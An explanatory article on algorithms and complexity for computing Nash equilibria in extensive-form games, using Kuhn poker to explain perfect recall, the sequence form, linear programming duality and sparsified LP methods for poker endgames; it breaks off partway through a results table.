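# Computing Nash equilibria in extensive-form games with perfect recall: algorithms and complexity

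## What does it mean to solve a game with hidden information?

An extensive-form game represents play as a tree. Each internal node is a point where someone moves, each branch is an available action, and each leaf is an outcome with a payoff for every player. Chance can move too, as when a dealer shuffles, and players may have to act without knowing where in the tree they are. Game theorists use this format to model poker, auctions, negotiations and other situations where people act over time with different information.

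Solving such a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. The concept goes back to *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Efficient methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, provided neither player forgets anything. For games with three or more players, or two-player games that aren't zero-sum, no efficient general method is known, and there is good evidence that none exists.

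### The tree and what the players know

The standard small example is Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts an ante of 1 into the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either checks (stays in without betting) or bets 1. After a bet, player 2 either folds, losing the ante, or calls by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins. After a check, player 2 either checks or bets 1. If player 2 checks, the higher card wins, and if player 2 bets, player 1 has to fold or call. The winner gains 2 if a bet is called and 1 otherwise.

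The game tree starts with a chance node whose six branches are the six ways to deal two cards from three, each with probability 1/6. Each deal leads to four decision nodes and five leaves, one leaf for each course the betting can take, so the tree has 24 decision nodes and 30 leaves.

Information sets add the hidden information to the tree. Each one is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player has to behave the same way at all of them. When player 1 has just been dealt a queen, player 2 could hold the jack or the king, and the nodes for these two cases form one information set. Each player has six information sets in Kuhn poker, since there are three possible cards and two betting situations in which that player might have to act.

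The grouping of nodes into information sets is part of a game's rules, just as the tree is. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this by changing what the players know in Kuhn poker while keeping the moves and payoffs the same. If the dealer tells player 1 what player 2 holds, player 1's information sets split into single nodes. If player 2 may not look at their own card, they cannot tell the six deals apart and have just two information sets, one after a check and one after a bet. All these games have the same 30 leaves, but people would play them quite differently.

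A game in which every information set is a single node has perfect information. Chess is like this, and Kuhn poker is not.

### Strategies and perfect recall

A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every information set. In Kuhn poker, player 2 must decide, for each of the three cards, what to do after a check and what to do after a bet. That gives four plans per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pure strategies. Player 1 has only three meaningfully different plans per card (bet; check and then fold; check and then call), because a player 1 who bets does not act again. Counting only these, player 1 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. The normal form of the game is a table with a row for each of player 1's strategies, a column for each of player 2's, and the average payoff in each cell. For Kuhn poker, this table has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells, while the game tree has 30 leaves.

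Poker players need to be unpredictable, so following one fixed plan is not enough. They can randomize in two natural ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over whole plans, so the player picks one plan at random before the cards are dealt and then follows it. A behavior strategy is a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, so the player randomizes again at each decision. Behavior strategies are far more compact. Player 2's behavior strategy has six free numbers, compared with 63 for a mixed strategy.

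Six numbers can replace the 63 if the player has perfect recall, meaning that the player always remembers all their own past moves and everything they once knew. Without it, they may not be enough. Formally, the paths from the root to any two nodes in the same information set must pass through the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Some authors, Farina among them, mention only the actions. This is equivalent as long as actions at different information sets have different names, so that "check with a jack" and "check with a queen" count as two actions. Suppose player 1 checks, faces a bet, and by then has forgotten which card they hold. The three possible cards now lead to the same information set through three different earlier ones, so perfect recall fails.

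Perfect recall is a much weaker requirement than perfect information, though the two are easily confused. It requires only that players remember what they once knew, so a poker player can have a flawless memory and still not know the opponent's cards. The assumption is also nearly universal in the theory. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger observe that formal definitions of extensive-form games vary but invariably come with it.

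Kuhn's theorem (1953) establishes that in a game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, and vice versa. Two strategies are equivalent if they reach every leaf with the same probability, whatever the other players do. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) gives a full proof, and its main construction is short.

Take a mixed strategy and an action *a* at some information set *I*. Let *r(a)* be the total probability of all the plans that include *a* and also every earlier action the player must take to get to *I*. Let *r(I)* be the total probability of the plans that include those earlier actions, whatever they prescribe at *I* itself. The behavior strategy then plays *a* with probability

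*b(a) = r(a) / r(I).*

This fraction is the probability that the plan in use prescribes *a*, given that the plan allows the player to reach *I*. If *r(I)* is zero, the player never reaches *I*, so any distribution over the actions there will do. Multiplying these fractions along a path through the tree cancels each denominator with the numerator before it, leaving the probability that the mixed strategy follows the whole path.

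For example, suppose player 1 with a queen uses the plan "bet" with probability 1/2, "check, then call" with probability 1/4 and "check, then fold" with probability 1/4. In the corresponding behavior strategy, player 1 bets with probability 1/2. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, player 1 calls with probability (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

The phrase "every earlier action the player must take to get to *I*" relies on perfect recall, because it assumes that the player takes the same earlier actions to reach every node of *I*. If two nodes of *I* required different actions, *r(I)* would have a different value at each, and the player, who can't tell the nodes apart, could not use both fractions. Some games without perfect recall do have mixed strategies that no behavior strategy can reproduce. Converting a behavior strategy into a mixed one is simpler, since the player can make all the random choices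 in advance, and the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its separate actions.

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, which Kuhn published three years before the theorem, shows how much redundancy this removes. It lists twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1, and all the other optimal strategies are mixtures of these. The twelve correspond to only seven different behavior strategies, which all lie on a single line.

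### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against fixed strategies of everyone else. With perfect recall, a single pass from the bottom of the tree to the top finds one. At each of the player's information sets, the pass weights the nodes by the probability that chance and the other players bring the game there, picks the action with the highest weighted average payoff, and carries the resulting payoffs up the tree. The weights can leave out the player's own earlier actions because perfect recall makes these the same for every node in the set, so including them would scale all the weights equally.

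Take a timid player 2 who bets and calls with the king and never with anything else. What should player 1 do?

- With the jack, player 2 is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. A bet wins 1 from the queen, which folds, and loses 2 to the king, for an average of −1/2. Checking loses 1 either way. Player 1 should bluff.
- With the queen, betting again averages −1/2. Checking wins 1 from the jack, and against the king player 1 can fold and lose 1, for an average of 0. Player 1 should check.
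- With the king, player 1 wins 1 whatever they do, since player 2 never puts in more money with a worse card.

The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns (−1/2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/6 per hand.

Whether 1/6 per hand is a lot for player 1 to win depends on what player 1 could expect against good play. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the value of the game, the average amount that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can hold player 1 to. Every equilibrium yields it. In Kuhn poker the value is −1/18, so player 1 loses slightly on average in equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average result against a best response falls short of the game's value to the player using it. The timid player 2 should win 1/18 per hand but loses 1/6 to a best response, so their exploitability is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero.

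Iterative algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so the usual target is an ε-equilibrium, a strategy profile (one strategy per player) from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amounts the players could gain by deviating add up to the sum of their exploitabilities, so a pair of strategies with small exploitabilities is an ε-equilibrium with a small ε. Outside zero-sum games, ε-equilibrium still makes sense, but exploitability in this form does not, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs and there is no single value to compare with.

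These definitions also let us check a proposed solution with little computation, which is often much easier than finding one. For example, *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) presents formulas for playing Kuhn poker with a deck of *n* cards. It doesn't prove the formulas correct, but it computes their exploitability for every deck size from 3 to 500 cards and gets a value below 10⁻¹⁴ each time.

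### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

The three-card game has infinitely many equilibria, none of them in pure strategies. They form a family with one parameter, γ, the probability that player 1 opens with a bet when holding the king. γ can take any value from 0 to 1, and it determines the rest of the equilibrium.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens: probability of betting | γ/3 | 0 | γ |
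| Player 1 has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 + γ/3 | 1 |
| Player 2 after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 facing a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Player 1 may slow-play the king as often as they like, but must then bluff with the jack exactly a third as often as they bet the king. Some papers describe the same family of equilibria using the bluffing probability as the parameter instead. In *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which uses these equilibria as a reference opponent for a learning program, this probability ranges from 0 to 1/3.

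The thirds come from making the opponent indifferent. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 1 has either the jack or the king, and bets the jack one third as often as the king. Calling therefore wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average of −1, the same as folding, so player 2 is indifferent between them. Player 2 must also call at the right frequency. If player 2 called with the queen less than a third of the time, player 1 should bluff with every jack, and if player 2 called more often, player 1 should bet every king. At exactly one third, player 1 gains nothing from either change.

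Player 1 averages −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king against player 2's strategy in the table. The mean of the three is −1/18, which matches the value of the game. Kuhn attributed player 1's disadvantage to being forced to take the initiative.

Kuhn also showed that the solution depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. When the bet is smaller than the ante, each player has a unique optimal strategy. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, the game has a pure equilibrium without bluffing, in which player 1 never opens with a bet and player 2 bets only with the king. The value of the game is then 0. So hidden information usually, but not always, forces players to randomize.

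Researchers still use Kuhn poker to test equilibrium-finding algorithms because its solution is known. A correct method for zero-sum games should arrive at one of the game's equilibria and a value of −1/18 for the first player.

### Why working backward fails

A game without hidden information can be solved by a simple standard method, backward induction, which Kroer (2022) describes in *Extensive-Form Games*. The method starts at a decision node whose branches all lead straight to leaves, chooses the best action for the player who moves there, and replaces the node with the leaf that this action leads to. It replaces a chance node with a leaf holding its expected payoffs. These steps repeat until only the root is left, and the chosen actions form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

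Backward induction works in games of perfect information because the best move at a node depends only on what lies below it. This no longer holds when information is hidden. In Kuhn poker, whether player 2 should call with a queen depends on how often player 1 bets with a jack, a decision higher up in the tree. How often player 1 should bet with a jack depends in turn on how often player 2 calls with a queen, so neither decision can be solved before the other.

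*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show that the trouble goes further than the nodes just above. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 on average if it landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails, or play, in which case player 2 guesses how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

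Even after player 1 chooses to play, player 2's correct strategy depends on the payoffs for selling. The part of the game that remains looks symmetric, but player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing then earns player 1 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 can't average more than 0 overall. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would sell with heads and play with tails, for an average of 0.75. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the part of the game where player 2 guesses would be unchanged.

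Even if player 2 is given player 1's equilibrium strategy, and so knows exactly how likely each side of the coin is once player 1 has chosen to play, player 2 still can't solve the rest of the game alone. In equilibrium player 1 has to play equally often with heads and with tails, or player 2 would have a clearly better guess. Player 2 therefore faces even odds, and every way of guessing has the same expected payoff, including "always heads", which is a terrible strategy in the game as a whole. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives another small example of this problem, and reports that programs which re-solve parts of a game this way can end up with highly exploitable strategies. Player 2's strategy must also give player 1 no reason to change how they reach the subgame, and that constraint applies to the whole tree at once.

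### The size of the tree as a measure

Because the whole game tree is the input, the natural measure of difficulty is how running time grows with the number of nodes in the tree. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. Backward induction and computing a best response are both efficient, since their running times grow in direct proportion to the number of nodes.

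The normal form can be exponentially larger than the game tree. A player with *d* information sets and two actions at each has up to 2^*d* plans, and von Stengel shows in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* that dropping the redundant ones, as Kuhn did for player 1, does not prevent this growth in general. Kuhn poker with a 13-card deck has only 13 × 12 = 156 deals and 780 leaves, but player 2 has 26 information sets and so 2²⁶ pure strategies, about 67 million. For a long time, the standard way to solve an extensive-form game was to convert it to normal form first, which was impractical for all but tiny trees. Behavior strategies are compact, but the probability of reaching a leaf is a product of the probabilities of several of a player's own choices, which makes the payoff hard to optimize. The sequence form removes that difficulty through a change of variables.

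An algorithm that is efficient in this sense can still be infeasible, because the game tree may be too large. Brown and Sandholm put two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, at 10¹³ decision points, and the no-limit version at 10¹⁶¹. Games with perfect information can also be huge. Kroer cites estimates of about 10⁴⁵ nodes for chess and 10¹⁷² for Go. Those figures are close to the usual counts of distinct positions, so the full trees, which list every order of moves separately, are larger still. Nobody can store such a tree or traverse it even once. For games of that size, people solve a smaller imitation of the game, called an abstraction, or compute parts of the strategy during play, with the precautions that Coin Toss shows are necessary.

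## How does linear programming solve two-player zero-sum games?

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. In the late 1940s John von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed that every two-player zero-sum game in normal form can be written as a linear program, as von Stengel (1999) recounts in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*. The variables are the probabilities with which a player uses each plan, and the program finds the probabilities that give that player the best guaranteed average payoff. Linear program solvers are fast and widely available, so this works well as long as the payoff table is small.

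The difficulty with a game tree is that the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of information sets. Merging redundant plans doesn't always help. In an example from von Stengel, player 2 picks one of *ℓ* options, and player 1 sees the choice and answers left or right. The tree has only 2*ℓ* leaves, but player 1 has 2^*ℓ* plans, and no two of them are equivalent. With 50 options, the tree has 100 leaves and player 1 has more than 10¹⁵ plans.

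Backward induction would solve that game, since it has no hidden information. But von Stengel also describes trees with hidden information that cannot be split into separately solvable parts, and in which the number of plans, even after merging, grows exponentially in the square root of the number of nodes.

One way around the problem is to work with a few plans at a time and generate more from the tree when needed, as Robert Wilson did in 1972. The sequence form does away with plans altogether. I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and von Stengel credits Reinhard Selten (1988), Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) and himself (1996) with finding it independently.

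### Sequences instead of plans

A sequence is the list of a player's own information sets and actions on the path from the root to some point in the tree. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has 13 sequences. Four are for the jack: J*k* (check), J*b* (bet), J*kf* (check, then fold to a bet) and J*kc* (check, then call a bet). The queen and the king have four each, and the last is the empty sequence ∅, for when player 1 has not moved yet.

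Player 2 also has 13 sequences, compared with 64 complete plans. For each card, player 2 can answer a check with *k* or *b* and a bet with *f* or *c*, and never moves twice.

A player with perfect recall has one sequence for every action at every information set, plus the empty sequence. The number of sequences therefore can't exceed the number of nodes in the tree. In Kuhn poker with a 13-card deck, player 2 has 53 sequences, compared with about 67 million pure strategies.

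A realization plan is a vector *x* that gives, for each sequence, the product of the player's own action probabilities along it, leaving out those of chance and the opponent. If player 1 checks the king half the time and then always calls, *x*(K*k*) is 1/2 and *x*(K*kc*) is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. These are the quantities *r(a)* from the proof of Kuhn's theorem.

Realization plans have to satisfy some simple equations. The empty sequence has probability 1, because a product of no factors is 1. At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue from it add up to the probability of the sequence that leads to it. For player 1 in Kuhn poker this gives seven equations:

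- *x*(∅) = 1
- *x*(J*k*) + *x*(J*b*) = *x*(∅)
- *x*(J*kf*) + *x*(J*kc*) = *x*(J*k*)
- *x*(Q*k*) + *x*(Q*b*) = *x*(∅)
- *x*(Q*kf*) + *x*(Q*kc*) = *x*(Q*k*)
- *x*(K*k*) + *x*(K*b*) = *x*(∅)
- *x*(K*kf*) + *x*(K*kc*) = *x*(K*k*)

All 13 entries must also be at least zero. In matrix notation, the constraints are *Ex = e*, *x* ≥ 0, where *E* has a row for each equation and a column for each sequence, and *e* is a vector with a 1 at the top and zeros below. The part of *E* for the jack looks like this, and its last two rows repeat for each of the other two cards, in that card's own columns.

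| Equation | ∅ | J*k* | J*b* | J*kf* | J*kc* | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| First decision with the jack | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| Facing a bet with the jack | | −1 | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2's equations, *Fy = f* with *y* ≥ 0, are even simpler. Since player 2 acts only once, all six information sets follow directly from the empty sequence, and the probabilities of the two answers at each set must add up to 1.

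Turning a realization plan back into a behavior strategy takes the division from Kuhn's theorem: the entry for the sequence ending in an action, divided by the entry for the sequence before it. Take the equilibrium with γ = 1/2, in which player 1 opens with a bet half the time when holding the king:

| Card | *k* | *b* | *kf* | *kc* | Probability of calling after a check and a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
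| Jack | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 ÷ 5/6 = 0 |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 |
| King | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1 |

Every nonnegative vector that satisfies the equations comes from some behavior strategy, which these divisions recover.

Averaging two realization plans entry by entry gives the realization plan of a player who tosses a fair coin before the game to choose between the two strategies. Averaging two behavior strategies decision by decision usually does not give a strategy equivalent to that coin toss. The realization plans form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, whose corners correspond to pure strategies.

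### Where perfect recall comes in

Each equation above has a single term on its right-hand side because perfect recall gives each information set a single parent sequence. The player makes the same earlier moves to reach every node in the set, so only the weight of that sequence is split among the available actions.

If player 1 forgets the card after checking, as in the earlier example, the information set for facing a bet has three parent sequences, J*k*, Q*k* and K*k*. The player has to call with the same probability *p* in all three cases, so the realization plan must satisfy

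*x*(J*kc*) = *p x*(J*k*),  *x*(Q*kc*) = *p x*(Q*k*),  *x*(K*kc*) = *p x*(K*k*).

Both *p* and the entries of *x* are unknown, so these equations multiply unknowns together and are not linear. The set of allowed vectors is not a polytope either, because the average of two allowed vectors may require different calling probabilities for different cards. The linear program therefore no longer works, and solving two-player zero-sum games without perfect recall is NP-hard.

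### The payoff matrix

Behavior strategies are hard to optimize because they require multiplying a player's own probabilities. A realization plan stores each of these products as a single entry, so the probability of reaching a leaf is one entry of *x* times one entry of *y* times the probability of the chance moves along the path.

The payoff matrix *A* collects the chance probabilities and the payoffs. It has a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2. To fill it in, take each leaf, multiply player 1's payoff by the probability of the chance moves leading there, and add the result to the entry for the two sequences that end at that leaf. All other entries are zero. The expected payoff to player 1 is

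*xᵀAy*,

which means the sum, over all pairs of sequences, of player 1's entry times the matrix entry times player 2's entry. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) If either player's strategy is fixed, the payoff is a linear function of the other's.

For Kuhn poker, *A* has 13 × 13 = 169 entries, of which 30 are nonzero, one for each leaf. Here are the five for the deal in which player 1 gets the jack and player 2 the queen. The deal has probability 1/6, so a loss of 1 appears as −1/6 and a loss of 2 as −1/3.

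| Player 1's sequence | Q*k*: check after a check | Q*b*: bet after a check | Q*f*: fold to a bet | Q*c*: call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J*k* | −1/6 | | | |
| J*b* | | | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| J*kf* | | −1/6 | | |
| J*kc* | | −1/3 | | |

The payoff matrix *A* has no more nonzero entries than the tree has leaves, so the sequence form, which consists of *E*, *F* and *A*, is about as large as the tree.

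### From a best response to an equilibrium

An equilibrium requires finding both players' strategies at once, and the payoff *xᵀAy* contains products of the two sets of unknowns. Linear programming can't handle such products directly, so we start with a problem in which one strategy is fixed.

Suppose player 2's plan *y* is known. The vector *Ay* is then just a list of numbers, one for each of player 1's sequences, and a best response solves the linear program

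maximize *xᵀ(Ay)* subject to *Ex = e*, *x* ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. The dual of the best-response problem is

minimize *eᵀu* subject to *Eᵀu* ≥ *Ay*.

The vector *u* has one entry, *u*₀, for the start of the game and one for each of player 1's information sets. Because the first entry of *e* is 1 and the rest are 0, *eᵀu* equals *u*₀.

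It takes one line to see why the two problems belong together. For any realization plan *x* and any *u* that satisfies the dual constraints,

*xᵀAy* ≤ *xᵀEᵀu* = *(Ex)ᵀu* = *eᵀu* = *u*₀.

The inequality holds because the entries of *x* are nonnegative, so every feasible *u*₀ is an upper bound on player 1's payoff against *y*. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that the smallest such bound equals player 1's highest payoff against *y*, so solving the dual gives the value of a best response.

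The dual constraints have a concrete meaning in the game. There is one for each sequence σ of player 1. If σ ends with an action at information set *I*, the constraint is

*u(I)* ≥ *(Ay)(σ)* + the sum of *u(I′)* over all information sets *I′* that come directly after σ.

The term *(Ay)(σ)* is the payoff from leaves where player 1 does not act again after σ, weighted by the probability that chance and player 2 bring the game there. The rest is what player 1 can still earn by acting again. So *u(I)* must be at least as large as the payoff from each action at *I*, and minimizing lowers it to the largest of these payoffs. This is the bottom-up pass for computing a best response, written as inequalities.

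The player 2 strategy of betting and calling only with the king is a good test. The weights include the probability of the deal, so each number below is a third of the average for that card.

| Player 1's card | *u* when facing a bet | Check | Bet | *u* at the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 (fold) | −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen | −1/6 (fold) | 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
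| King | 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last column adds up to *u*₀ = 1/6, the same as the bottom-up pass gave.

The dual is useful because *y* appears in it only once, in the constraint *Eᵀu* ≥ *Ay*, and nothing multiplies it except the known matrix *A*. So *y* can stop being a fixed list of numbers and become a variable, and the problem stays linear. In a zero-sum game player 2 wants player 1's best response to earn as little as possible, and therefore solves

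minimize *eᵀu* subject to *Eᵀu − Ay* ≥ 0, *Fy = f*, *y* ≥ 0.

The minimization now covers *u* and *y* together. For a fixed *y*, minimizing over *u* gives the best-response payoff against *y*, and minimizing over *y* makes that payoff as small as possible.

The dual of this joint program is player 1's problem, which is to maximize *fᵀv* subject to *Ex = e*, *Fᵀv* ≤ *Aᵀx* and *x* ≥ 0, where the vector *v* has one entry for each of player 2's equations. Duality again makes the two optimal values equal, so the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee is also the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, and any pair of optimal solutions, one from each program, is an equilibrium. Standard solvers usually return both solutions in one run.

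For Kuhn poker, player 2's program has 20 unknowns (7 + 13), 13 inequalities and 7 equations, not counting the condition *y* ≥ 0. Only 68 of the coefficients in these constraints are nonzero. With a 13-card deck, the program has 80 unknowns and fewer than a thousand nonzero coefficients.

In the three-card game the optimal entries of *u* at player 1's first decisions are −1/3 with the jack, −1/9 with the queen and 7/18 with the king, and they add up to the game's value of −1/18. Three of the 13 inequalities are strict at the optimum, and they correspond to three actions: calling with the jack, opening with a bet on the queen, and folding the king. An equilibrium strategy has to give these actions probability zero, because any weight on them would lower player 1's payoff below *u*₀. This link between strict inequalities and zero probability, called complementary slackness, also holds when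 the players' interests are not opposed, though the equilibrium conditions then no longer reduce to a linear program.

A pair of solutions is also easy to check without trusting the solver. Any *y* and *u* that satisfy player 2's constraints give an upper bound on the value of the game, and any *x* and *v* that satisfy player 1's constraints give a lower bound. If the bounds agree, both strategies are optimal, and if they differ by ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

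### How many steps it takes

The size of this program grows linearly with the size of the tree. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first algorithm to solve linear programs in polynomial time, so computing an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. If the payoffs and chance probabilities are fractions, the equilibrium can be computed exactly, because some optimal solution consists of fractions whose length is polynomial in the length of the input.

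Until recently this result came with a qualification, which Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The guarantee for the ellipsoid method depends on the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits needed to write down the data. Longer numbers make each multiplication slower in any algorithm, but they also raise the upper bound on the number of operations the ellipsoid method needs. In a game, the long numbers would be payoffs and chance probabilities. Two games with the same tree and information sets could have very different guarantees if one had payoffs of 1 and 2 and the other had payoffs with a thousand digits.

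An algorithm without this defect is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists for linear programming was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm on 24 November 2026 that settles the question. The algorithm is deterministic, and the paper's key claims were checked in the proof assistant Lean, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

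The new algorithm, applied to the sequence form, finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in a number of arithmetic steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the tree alone. Backward induction and the best-response pass already had such a bound, since each does a fixed amount of work per node.

Games with small whole-number payoffs and simple chance moves gain little from this, even in theory. Éva Tardos showed in 1986 that the number of steps need not depend on the digits in the objective function or the right-hand sides of the constraints, only on those in the constraint matrix. In the game program, the constraint matrix contains the payoffs as the entries of *A*, so payoffs with many digits remained a problem. Treating games separately from other linear programs was no easy way to avoid the question, because linear programs can themselves be written as zero-sum games.

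On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomially many edges always connects any two corners of a polytope. The disproof rules out a polynomial guarantee for the textbook simplex method, which walks from corner to corner along the edges, but not for the versions used in practice, which shift the constraints slightly. Huiberts and colleagues have already proved that simplex methods with such shifts take polynomial time.

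### Rhode Island hold'em

In the mid-2000s, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the linear program to solve a large game, Rhode Island hold'em, whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Researchers designed this poker game as a test case. It uses a 52-card deck and has three rounds of betting. Each player gets one private card, and two shared cards follow one at a time.

Written out directly, the sequence form of this game is a linear program with about 91 million rows and as many columns, far too large for any solver of the time. Gilpin and Sandholm first ran an algorithm that merges situations whose differences can't matter, such as hands that are identical except for the names of the suits. An equilibrium of the smaller game converts back into an equilibrium of the full one. Merging reduced the program to about 1.2 million rows and columns with 50 million nonzero coefficients, which the solver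 then needed 7 days and 17 hours and 25 gigabytes of memory to solve.

The merging step took less than a second, so almost all the computing time went into the linear program. Storing 50 million coefficients takes less than a gigabyte, but the solver needed more memory because it used an interior-point method (also called a barrier method), which solves a large system of linear equations at every step. Solving each system turns many zero entries into nonzero ones, which the solver must also store.

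### Why memory became the limit

Even a solver with no such overhead has to hold the payoff matrix in memory. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, identify this as the main reason researchers had given up on linear programming for large games. Linear programming does well on accuracy, since a typical algorithm needs a roughly constant number of extra iterations for each additional decimal digit. The main competitor is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which repeatedly adjusts both players' strategies and averages them. Its worst-case bound on the number of iterations grows a hundredfold for each extra digit. The bound for first-order methods, which work on the same polytopes of realization plans, grows tenfold.

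CFR needs less storage than a linear programming solver. It stores a few numbers per sequence and can compute each payoff from the rules of the game when it reaches a leaf, while a linear programming solver needs the full matrix *A*, which has up to one entry per leaf. The difference is small in games with perfect information, which have about as many final sequences as leaves, but it is large in poker. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so for each way the betting can end, the players have a couple of thousand sequences between them but over a million possible pairs of hands. One endgame that Zhang and Sandholm tested has about 95,000 sequences and 58.7 million nonzero payoffs.

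Their remedy uses a pattern in these payoffs. Suppose there are *n* hands in order of strength and the stronger one wins a fixed pot. The payoff matrix then has wins on one side of the diagonal, losses on the other, and zeros only on the diagonal. But the inequality for each of player 2's hands can use the total probability of player 1's weaker hands instead of listing them separately. The program can therefore store these totals in extra variables that the inequalities share.

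To do this with fewer coefficients, we can split the hands into a weaker and a stronger half. Every hand in the stronger half beats every hand in the weaker half, so a single total covers all *n*²/4 of these results. We then split each half in the same way, and so on. The number of coefficients needed, *S(n)*, satisfies *S(n) = n + 2S(n/2)*, so it is about *n* log₂ *n*. For a thousand hands, this means about ten coefficients per hand instead of several hundred.

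Zhang and Sandholm write *A = Â + UVᵀ*, where *Â*, *U* and *V* together have far fewer nonzero entries than *A*. They add the variables *w = Uᵀx* to the program and replace the constraint *Fᵀv* ≤ *Aᵀx* with *Fᵀv* ≤ *Vw + Âᵀx*. The new program gives the exact solution to the original game, and any standard solver can run it.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm finds the factors without using any knowledge of poker. It looks for a column *u* and a row *vᵀ* whose product matches as many entries of *A* as possible, subtracts the product, and repeats the process on what is left. Finding the best pair is NP-hard, so the algorithm searches for a good one instead. It fixes *u* and picks for each column the multiple of *u* that turns the most entries into zeros, then fixes *v* and does the same for the rows, alternating until nothing improves. It starts from a vector with a single nonzero entry because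 a random vector would almost never match two entries at once. This greedy approach can do very badly in the worst case, but it worked well on poker.

The singular value decomposition, the more familiar way to compress a matrix, doesn't work here because the few factors it uses to approximate *A*, and the errors left over, are usually full of nonzero entries. For one simple matrix with 2*n* nonzero entries, it would increase the number to the order of *n*².

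### How the compressed programs perform

Zhang and Sandholm first compared the methods on 13 benchmark games, using a commercial solver, Gurobi, and a general-purpose implementation of CFR, each on a single processor core. They ran four recent variants of CFR and counted only the best one for each game. On most of the games every linear programming method won. For a 13-card version of Leduc poker, a small research game, compression cut the payoff matrix from 95,056 entries to 31,522. The interior-point method then needed 0.24 seconds and the simplex method 2.4, against 1,823 seconds for CFR to reach a gap of 10⁻⁴. (The gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, with payoffs scaled so that the largest matrix entry is 1.)

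This comparison is unfavorable to CFR, which had to load the whole payoff matrix like the other methods and so lost its main advantage. The simplex method did not solve three of the 13 games within half an hour.

The second experiment was fairer. It compared Gurobi with a version of CFR written specially for poker, on endgames that the poker program Libratus had met in no-limit Texas hold'em, with only a few bet sizes allowed. Eight of the endgames begin on the river, the last betting round. Zhang and Sandholm gave CFR as much time as the fastest linear programming method had taken, including the time for compression. The table shows three of the eight, with the gap measured in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

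| River endgame | Payoff entries before and after compression | Compression plus simplex | Simplex without compression | Gap, compressed simplex | Gap, CFR in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.7 million → 0.74 million | 145 s + 364 s, 259 MB | 2,904 s, 5,569 MB | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
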